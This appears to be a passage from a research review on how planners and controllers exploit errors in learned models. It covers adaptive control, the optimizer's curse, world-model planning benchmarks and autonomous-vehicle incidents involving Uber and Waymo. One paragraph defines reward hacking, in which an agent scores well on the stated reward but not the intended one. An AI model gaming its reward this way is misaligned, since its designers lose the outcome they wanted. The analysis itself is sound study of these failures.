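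Dydek and colleagues also simulated a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same assumed failure. One simulated failure cannot establish their conclusion that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with this controller.

### Robust adaptive control

The Rohrs counterexample prompted researchers to develop *robust adaptive control*, which limits what adaptation can do. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, describe three common methods and their close equivalents in machine learning:

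- **Projection** keeps the parameters within fixed bounds. Machine learning uses the same idea in projected gradient descent.
- **σ-modification** constantly pulls the parameters towards zero, like the penalty on large weights in neural network training. In the Rohrs example, the rule for K becomes dK/dt = −ye − σK, and drift stops when the two terms balance on average.
- **A dead zone** stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. In machine learning, early stopping likewise ends training before a model starts to fit noise.

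With all of these methods, the output no longer follows the reference exactly, because the pull towards zero acts even when the parameters are right. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, calculated the trade-off in the Rohrs example for a related method, in the limit of very fast adaptation. A parameter ν sets the strength of the correction, and the system is stable only if ν is above 0.117. At ν = 0.426, the loop could tolerate a further 45 degrees of lag, and by Nguyen's equations its output settles at about 90% of a constant command. At ν = 1, it could tolerate about 78 degrees, but the output reaches only 80% of the command. Nguyen notes that these methods cannot entirely remove the problem if the designer does not fully know the nature of the uncertainty.

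A different approach, *L1 adaptive control*, estimates disturbances quickly but filters fast changes out of the controller's corrections. The filter limits the loop's bandwidth, the range of frequencies at which it responds strongly, which keeps the controller from acting at the frequencies where the model is least reliable.

In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2010), Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues recreated the counterexample in flight with a small uncrewed aircraft. They added artificial dynamics that brought the aircraft's lag to 180 degrees at 1.6 rad/s. When they commanded turns that oscillated at this frequency, the parameters of a standard adaptive controller drifted, and the controller commanded turn rates of more than 100 degrees per second. At 1.5 times the adaptation rate, the parameters drifted slowly at first and then grew very rapidly.

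A modification similar to the σ-modification kept the aircraft stable, but it could not follow even the constant part of the command. The L1 controller also kept the aircraft stable and followed the constant part, but not the oscillation, which was too fast for its filter. In one flight, the researchers let the standard controller become unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

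These flights show that the instability occurs in real flight as well as in simulation, and that engineers can prevent it. They are less conclusive about which method is best, because the team included developers of L1 control and acknowledged that further tuning might improve the other methods. L1 control also has to satisfy a small-gain-type condition that involves the real system's dynamics and a bound on how strongly the disturbance can vary with the output, so the designer still needs some reliable knowledge of what the model leaves out.

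### Why a more accurate network can tolerate less error

A neural network can represent dynamics that a simple equation omits, but even a perfect fit to past data does not guarantee stability. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which a controller tries to bring an output y to zero. Each model in the family has a parameter θ and predicts that the next output will equal the input u, except when y is within 0.25 of θ. When y equals θ, the prediction is u − 2y. The true θ is 0, and the output starts at 1.

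At each step, the controller may choose a model whose θ equals the current output. This model fits all the past data exactly, because no earlier output was that close to θ. It predicts that the next output will be u − 2y, so the controller applies u = 2y to reach zero. The real system's next output is u, so the output doubles at each step, growing from 1 to 1,024 in ten steps. The remedy, as in robust adaptive control, is to keep θ within fixed bounds so that θ cannot match the output indefinitely. Li proves that the system is then stable.

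A more accurate model can also make the system less tolerant of the remaining error. The small-gain condition requires the product of the model error's gain and the nominal loop's gain to be below 1, and a change that lowers one gain may raise the other. Suppose a small network leaves a model error with a gain of 0.3, and the nominal loop has a gain of 2. The product is 0.6, so the system is stable. A larger network reduces the error's gain to 0.2 but responds so sharply to small changes that the nominal loop's gain rises to 10. The product is now 2, so the condition no longer guarantees stability.

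The usual measure of this sharpness is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the input change that caused it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that, for many common networks, multiplying together the greatest amplification of each layer gives an upper limit on this constant. If every layer can amplify a change by up to 1.5, the limit is about 58 for ten layers and 3,300 for twenty, although a trained network may be much smoother than the limit suggests.

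Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, tested the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on a landing drone. Near the ground, the drone's own airflow disturbs it in ways that are hard to model. A neural network predicted this disturbance, and a conventional estimator corrected the network's errors. In the stability analysis, the gains that connect tracking errors and estimation errors are proportional to the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. A looser limit lets the network fit the disturbance more closely but strengthens this connection. The researchers report the trade-off across flights in normal conditions and those outside the training data, such as a landing next to a slope. This evidence comes only from drone flights.

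Li's theorem covers a much broader class of neural network models. It guarantees stability if the unmodelled part stays below a threshold set relative to the size of recent inputs and outputs. A deeper or wider network may leave less unmodelled, but it can also lower the threshold.

The theorem's bound on the remaining tracking error also weakens as the number of parameters, d, grows. The part of the bound due to unmodelled dynamics is proportional to δ^(4/(d+2)), where δ is the relative size of those dynamics. For δ = 0.01, this factor is 0.01 with two parameters but 0.98 with a thousand, so for a large network, making the model more accurate barely improves the guarantee. The bound is a worst case, and real networks may do far better. Li leaves how the threshold depends on a network's architecture to future work, so a designer cannot yet use the theorem to determine how large a network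 is safe to use.

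## Why does optimising against a learned model find its errors?

A model's errors can also cause harm without unstable feedback. When a planner compares many candidate plans and picks the one with the best predicted score, that plan may be a good one or a bad one that the model overrates. *Model exploitation* means selecting actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. A planner can do this just by comparing enough plans, even if it has no information about where the model is wrong.

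### The selection effect

People who choose the option with the highest estimate also tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, as *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains. Suppose several options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates will average 0.85, and the highest of ten will average 1.54 (Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). With 1,000 options, the highest would average about 3.2.

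Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the chosen option is never better than its estimate on average. Let v be an option's true value and e its estimate. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

e(a) − v(a) ≥ e(a) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than a. The right side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left side averages zero or more.

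This effect makes a planner overconfident but does not by itself make its choices worse. If the errors are equally large for all plans, the plan with the best score is generally still the best one to choose, and a longer search still helps. A longer search does harm when the model is far more wrong about some plans than about others.

Suppose a planner wants the fastest route, and one route in a hundred takes an icy shortcut where the car will crash. The planner's model leaves out friction, so it rates the shortcut as the fastest, and the planner picks it whenever one of the routes it compares includes it. If the planner compares 10 random routes, the chance of this is about 10%. If it compares 300, the chance is 95%, even though the model is wrong about 1% of routes in both cases.

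### Why a low average error does not protect a planner

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, identify the error that matters. Let D be the true cost of a plan and D̂ its predicted cost, and let g be the largest difference between the two for any plan the planner considers. The planner picks the plan p with the lowest predicted cost, while the best plan is p*. Then

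D(p) ≤ D̂(p) + g ≤ D̂(p*) + g ≤ D(p*) + 2g,

so the chosen plan costs at most 2g more than the best one. The average prediction error on recorded data does not limit g, because a plan can lead to states that the data do not cover. A model can be perfect on every recorded state and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. In their experiments, success rates differed by 14 percentage points between copies of a model trained with different random seeds, and the usual one-step validation error did not predict which copies would do better.

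Overestimated costs can also do harm. You et al. write that only underestimated costs do, but this contradicts their own inequality. Suppose the best plan costs 1 but the model predicts 5, and another plan costs 4, as predicted. The planner picks the second plan, which costs 3 more than the best one, even though the model underestimated neither cost. Underestimates are more dangerous, however, because a plan can turn out worse than predicted only if the model underestimates its cost.

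### How a new policy changes the data

A planner can also create a distribution shift by acting differently from whoever produced the training data. Suppose a controller uses the straight line fitted to braking distances between 10 and 15 m/s to find the highest speed at which the car can stop within 38 m. It chooses about 30 m/s, well above any speed in the data, but a car at that speed needs 57 m to stop. The highest safe speed is about 24 m/s.

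In this example, the model's error also influenced the choice of speed. The line underestimates stopping distances by more as speed rises, so a controller that favours high speeds moves towards the speeds where the errors are largest. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the data distribution changes whenever the policy does, so developers normally have to collect new data after each update. A planner that works only from old recordings never gets the new data that could correct its model.

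### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value. The *value* of a policy is the expected sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the *discount factor*. If γ is 0.99 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

Suppose the model gets the rewards right but makes an error of up to δ in the probabilities of the next state, whatever the current state and action. The measure of error here is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any set of next states. According to the classical lemma, the model's estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

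γδ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 99 out of a possible 100, so a 1% error per step leaves almost no guarantee.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classical proof counts too much error. It assumes that another 1% of the probability goes wrong at every step, which adds up to more than all of it after 100 steps. We can get a better bound by imagining the model and the real system running side by side under the same policy, with their random events matched as closely as possible. They stay in the same state with a probability of at least 99% per step, so after t steps they are still together with a probability of at least 0.99ᵗ. Only the rewards after they separate can differ. Lobel and Parr express this as the overlap between two probability distributions and obtain the bound

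1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = 100 − 50.25 = 49.75.

The lemma's bound cannot be made smaller under these assumptions, because a model that omits a rare, permanent failure can reach it. For example, a machine might earn a reward of 1 at every step but have a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Its true value is 50.25, but a model that leaves out breakdowns predicts 100.

The policy that is best according to the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice this bound, or 99.5. Shorter horizons make the bound much smaller. With γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.83 out of a possible 10. This is one reason developers often limit rollouts in a learned model to fewer than ten steps.

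The lemma requires a limit on the model's error for every state and action, which Luo and colleagues describe as hard to achieve or assess in practice. They also give a version based on the average error over the recorded data, which a developer can estimate, but it adds a penalty for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 when the old policy chose each of two actions half the time and the new one chooses the first 50.25% of the time. In that case, even a model with no error on the recorded data has no useful guarantee.

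### When a model reverses the ranking of policies

A planner only needs to know which policy is better, so a model could misjudge every value and still lead to the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation in terms of rankings. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

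J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The main theorem applies to systems with finite numbers of states and actions. If the set of policies is large enough, any model of such a system is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real system does. The only other exception is the trivial case in which the model or the real system gives every policy the same value. A set is large enough if it contains some policy together with all the policies that result from slightly changing its action probabilities.

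The proof relies on a policy's value changing smoothly with its action probabilities. If some small change in those probabilities raises the true value and lowers the predicted one, the two values rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two rankings must be identical. The theorem still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in each state.

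The definition follows Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well on the reward its designers wrote down and badly on the one they intended. Their definition compares two reward functions instead of two models. Any case of model exploitation can be turned into reward hacking by constructing a suitable false reward function, but not all reward hacking can be turned into model exploitation. For example, if designers reward an agent for pressing one button when they wanted it to press another, the agent will do the wrong thing even with a perfect model of the world.

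The two problems also differ when there are only a few policies to choose from. With minor exceptions, some imperfect reward function preserves the correct ranking. The paper proves that no such guarantee exists for models, but its counterexample is harmless. Every possible model ranks the three policies in that task correctly, so no model is imperfect in the relevant sense.

A more practical result allows small reversals. Suppose we only worry if the real system favours one policy by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, such a reversal is impossible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter, is no longer than

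H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The paper derives this *safe horizon* from Lobel and Parr's bound. With a model error δ of 1% and a tolerance ε of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps would require cutting the model error to about 0.01%. Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most ε, so a planner that picks the policy with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy.

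The theorem does not show how often an optimiser finds a reversal or how much harm results. It applies equally to a nearly perfect model and a terrible one. The model might reverse the order of two policies with true values of 80.000 and 80.001, which would hardly matter. It might also reverse two policies so bad that no planner would consider either. Choosing a policy whose true value is within ε of the best loses at most ε. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

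### Plans that get worse with more search

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often planners lose good plans by searching for longer. They used three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, on simulated tasks, where they could run any plan and see the result. In each problem, the planner receives a starting point and an image of the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is as close as possible to the goal.

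Their main planner was the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). It draws 300 random action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then draws 300 new sequences that resemble those 30, and repeats the process for 30 iterations. Tian and colleagues carried out its current plan after every iteration.

In the Wall task, an agent has to move through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 search iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so the plans seemed to be improving if judged only by the planner's output.

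Among 50 candidates from iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. Among 50 from iteration 20, it was only 44%, so the planner was by then selecting mostly on the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but the plan fails. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has optimised until a classifier confidently gives the wrong answer. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that it solves at some iteration but not with its final plan. The table gives results for all 13 combinations they tested. MPPI, another widely used planner, works by random sampling.

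| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate (%) | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68 | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52 | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32 | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14 | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47 | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17 | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16 | 25 of 152 |
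| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8 | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6 | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0 | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7 | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7 | 12 of 165 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0 | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. Exploitation was common in these tests but not universal, and the same world model can be exploited heavily on one task and not at all on another.

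The adversarial rate overstates how much a longer search reduces overall success. On Wall, CEM with DINO-WM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration but never more than 56% of them at any one iteration, so it began solving some problems as it stopped solving others. After the peak, its success rate fell by a net 17 percentage points.

The worst results, on Wall, also have an unusual cause, which is an error in the published data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation error looked normal. It therefore predicted only half the true change in position, and the adversarial plans exploited this with actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate for CEM fell from 52% to 5%. Wall therefore shows how a planner can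 find a hidden flaw in a dataset, but it is a poor guide to how often planners fail with clean data. The losses on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, and on Reacher involve different data.

Replanning reversed much of the drop in success. Under the published procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 iterations, CEM reached 88% success with its second plan. A robot in a simulator can try again after a bad plan, unlike a car that has already taken the icy shortcut.

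### Why novelty scores miss these plans

Tian and colleagues found that an unfamiliar-looking predicted future was a poor reason to reject a plan. They tested several novelty scores on problems that CEM had already solved, to see whether the scores could separate later plans that failed from those that still worked. On a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect, the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63, and the predicted cost was no better.

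These scores fail because they measure the prediction, and the planner chose the plan because its prediction looks like the goal. A predicted arrival in the right room resembles real images of that room, even if the agent will end up on the wrong side of the wall. Scores based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, where many of the actions were unusually large. They reached at most 0.56 on Cube, where the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

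### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose testing whether a plan's actions agree with its predicted states. They train a small network to infer which actions led from one state to the next. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if these differ from the planned actions. If a plan contains a push of ten units but the predicted movement looks like the result of a push of five, the penalty makes the planner less likely to choose that plan.

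The world models in these tests predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same state. The network therefore predicts only the sum of the five actions. An earlier version of the idea, which compared the actions one by one, raised success on Wall to 64%. The table compares the main remedies on this task with DINO-WM and CEM, after a single search without replanning.

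| Method | Success on Wall (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard CEM | 39 |
| Three times as many candidates | 45 |
| Actions limited to the range of the training data | 52 |
| Search stopped early | 56 |
| Penalty for disagreement between models | 61 |
| Round-trip check | 76 |
| Model fine-tuned on corrected data, no check | 82 |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time and did not require retraining the world model. It raised the success rate from 64% to 79% on Cube, and from 56% to 94% on Wall for MPPI with JEPA-WM. It made little difference on Reacher, where the effect of the joint forces depends on more than their sum: the success rate was 41% with the check and 37% without it.

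For planners with a low adversarial rate, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes coincided with a lower success rate. Success fell from 100% to 92% with DINO-WM on PointMaze, and from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on PushT. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and leaving the check out if the rate is low.

The penalty also comes from a learned network, so a planner may be able to exploit that network's errors too. Consistent with this concern, success with the check on Wall fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, although it rose slightly on Cube.

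### Pessimism under uncertainty

*Pessimistic planning* lowers the score of a plan where the model is uncertain. A common method is to train several models, have each predict the outcome of the same plan, and penalise the plan in proportion to how much their predictions differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a stricter method called MOReL, in which any transition that is too uncertain leads to an artificial state that the agent cannot leave.

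Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which has a similar purpose, combines each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value, so that the chosen option no longer turns out worse than estimated on average. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker needs a source for the necessary probabilities. If the estimates are equally reliable and the options have the same prior, the correction lowers the high scores but doesn't change which option ranks first. To make better choices, a planner needs to know which predictions are less reliable.

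Disagreement between models doesn't always reveal their errors, because models trained on the same data can share the same error. The 61% in the table comes from a penalty for disagreement among five versions of DINO-WM's predictor. If all five learned the same wrong movement rate from the Wall data, the penalty would not have caught it, which may be why it did less well than the round-trip check. Even when pessimism works, it also steers the planner away from good plans in unfamiliar situations.

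### Retraining on the planner's own plans

If a planner's plans lead to situations where the model is wrong, a developer can carry out those plans, record what happens, and add the results to the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests this with DINO-WM and a planner that follows the model's gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost, so this planner can improve a single plan by repeatedly adjusting it instead of sampling hundreds of plans.

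Retraining helped less than they expected. They compared it with *adversarial training*, in which the developer slightly alters the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the correct next state. The table gives success rates with replanning, in per cent.

| Model and planner | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
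| Original model, gradient-based planner | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Retrained on the planner's own plans | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Adversarial training | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| Original model, CEM | 92 | 92 | 82 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. On PushT, they plotted how the planning cost changes with the actions and found many false low points where a gradient-based search can get stuck. Adversarial training, which does not need a simulator, removed many of these, while retraining on the planner's plans had little effect.

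Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, had more success with a different kind of retraining. They trained a policy to find situations in the video game Minecraft that a world model predicts badly, then trained the model on those situations. It then predicted better than a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary play. The method worked only when the policy was penalised strongly enough for departing from human-like behaviour. With a weak penalty, the policy learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large prediction errors but few useful examples. Güzel and colleagues did not test whether a planner would do better with the improved model.

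### Whether gradient-based planners exploit models more

A planner that follows a model's gradients can move directly towards the model's errors, so we might expect it to exploit them more than a planner that samples at random. Agrawal and colleagues found this on PointMaze. The gap between the predicted and the true result grew steadily during gradient-based planning, while CEM, which samples at random, showed practically none. Tian and colleagues likewise measured an adversarial rate of 0% for CEM with the same model on the same task. However, CEM's losses on Wall and Reacher show that random sampling does not always prevent exploitation.

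Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no extra exploitation of the learned model's errors by a gradient-based planner. The planner's task is to guide a simulated robot to a series of goals without touching hazards. It starts from a plan found by sampling. It then repeatedly replaces the learned model with a simpler approximation that holds near the current plan, and solves the simpler problem exactly.

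Younger compared the return each planner's model predicted with the return the robot received. The predictions were too high for all the planners, by about 2.1 to 2.2 points when looking 10 steps ahead and 2.4 to 2.6 points when looking 30 steps ahead. Some overestimation was expected because the value function was fitted to better-than-average outcomes in the data. When the gradient-based planner had a sampled start, its overestimate was within the range of the sampling planners at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 points above it at 30, which is not a significant difference. Without the sampled start, its overestimate was the largest of any planner at 20 and 30 steps. In the main comparison, the robot also touched a hazard in 58% of episodes without the sampled start, compared with 21% with it.

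The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Younger's planner begins with a reasonable plan and is penalised for moving far from it in one step, and its networks are smoother than usual by design. Either feature could limit exploitation, but Younger did not test them separately for this effect. The evidence also covers only two navigation tasks with two-dimensional actions.

Exploitation does not seem to have caused most of the accidents in these tests. With a safety margin of at least 10 cm, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came shortly after a plan that failed the safety condition in the model. The model had correctly predicted danger, but the robot had no fallback when the planner could not find a safe plan.

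## What has happened when deployed systems met situations they modelled badly?

When a planner fails in a simulator, researchers can run the same plan again and see which prediction was wrong. After a road accident or a missed diagnosis in a hospital, investigators have to work from logs, the company's explanation and the outcome. They can usually establish what the system did, but they often have to infer part of the reason.

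### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber gave the car's data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail.

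The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

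The log shows what this did to the woman's predicted path:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
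| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified her, it had no earlier positions from which to work out that she was moving sideways. When it kept one class long enough to build up some history, it used the goal for that class and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

Uber's software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross from their measured speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman in the crash as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing outside crosswalks. Lack of experience cannot explain the omission, because Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving,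 and Uber trained them to watch for them.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and travelling at 72 km/h. It could have stopped in about 42 m, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 m remained. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that, it planned only a gentle slowdown, because it was designed not to use emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

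The suppression probably made less difference than the prediction, although it looks like the worst decision in the sequence. If the car had braked at once within the same limits, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. With the more abrupt braking that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. As with the X-15-3, the faulty model was one cause among several. The log does not show why the classifier kept changing its output. The bicycle may have been the reason, but that is a guess.

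Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake in emergencies without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash. The engineers already knew what they had to fix, though, so it is weak evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it tested at no more than 40 km/h, with two operators in each car. At the time of the NTSB's report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop.

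### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The cars slowed or stopped first, then drove on too early. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

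Waymo explained the cause in the recall notice it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

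If this account is right, the road had not changed, but Waymo's change to one part of the software exposed a weakness in another part that had been harmless with the old predictions. The new predictions may well have been better on average, and a test of their accuracy alone could have missed the problem. Only Waymo can inspect the software, so the explanation rests on the company's own analysis.

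The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and reported no collisions. It had already updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

### Whether the school bus fix worked

The Austin school district in Texas counted 19 violations by Waymo taxis passing school buses. Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* that five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so those five violations do not prove that it failed.

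A later incident took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The car had stopped correctly and drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer, so this looks like a different failure from the one in the recall notice.

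On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which is a formal review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

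The figures show that the update did not end the problem, but without the total, it is hard to tell from "most" whether incidents became less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since. If there were ten incidents in the two months before the fix and twelve in the ten months after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.2. Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March is consistent with such a drop, although a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

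### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The company's original report is dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026).

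The stated defect is that a Waymo car may enter a construction zone because the software gives too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" fails to recognise the zone. If the software fails to recognise the zone, its model of the road is wrong, but if it recognises the zone and puts another hazard first, it may have the right model and the wrong ranking of dangers. Better training data might fix the recognition without fixing the ranking. Waymo's update addressed both problems, and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

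A deployed system can detect a danger and still respond to it badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping. Better detection would not have been enough to prevent this, because the software had already detected the danger.

Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the department cites recurring incursions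 into construction zones and a separate incident in which a car apparently tried to get around a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. The ban remains in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions near the Highway 101 site. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The Machine Record, a register that relies on press reports, lists two more Waymo recalls later that month. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy, and the other concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

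The repair did not end the behaviour. It is less certain whether the same defect caused cars to enter closed lanes in November, because a car can do this for several reasons and Waymo did not establish in its notice which one applied in May.

### The crash record of the whole fleet

Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) measured Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 against estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. Crashes of the second kind are rare, so that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The 56.7 million miles are also too few for a useful comparison of deaths.

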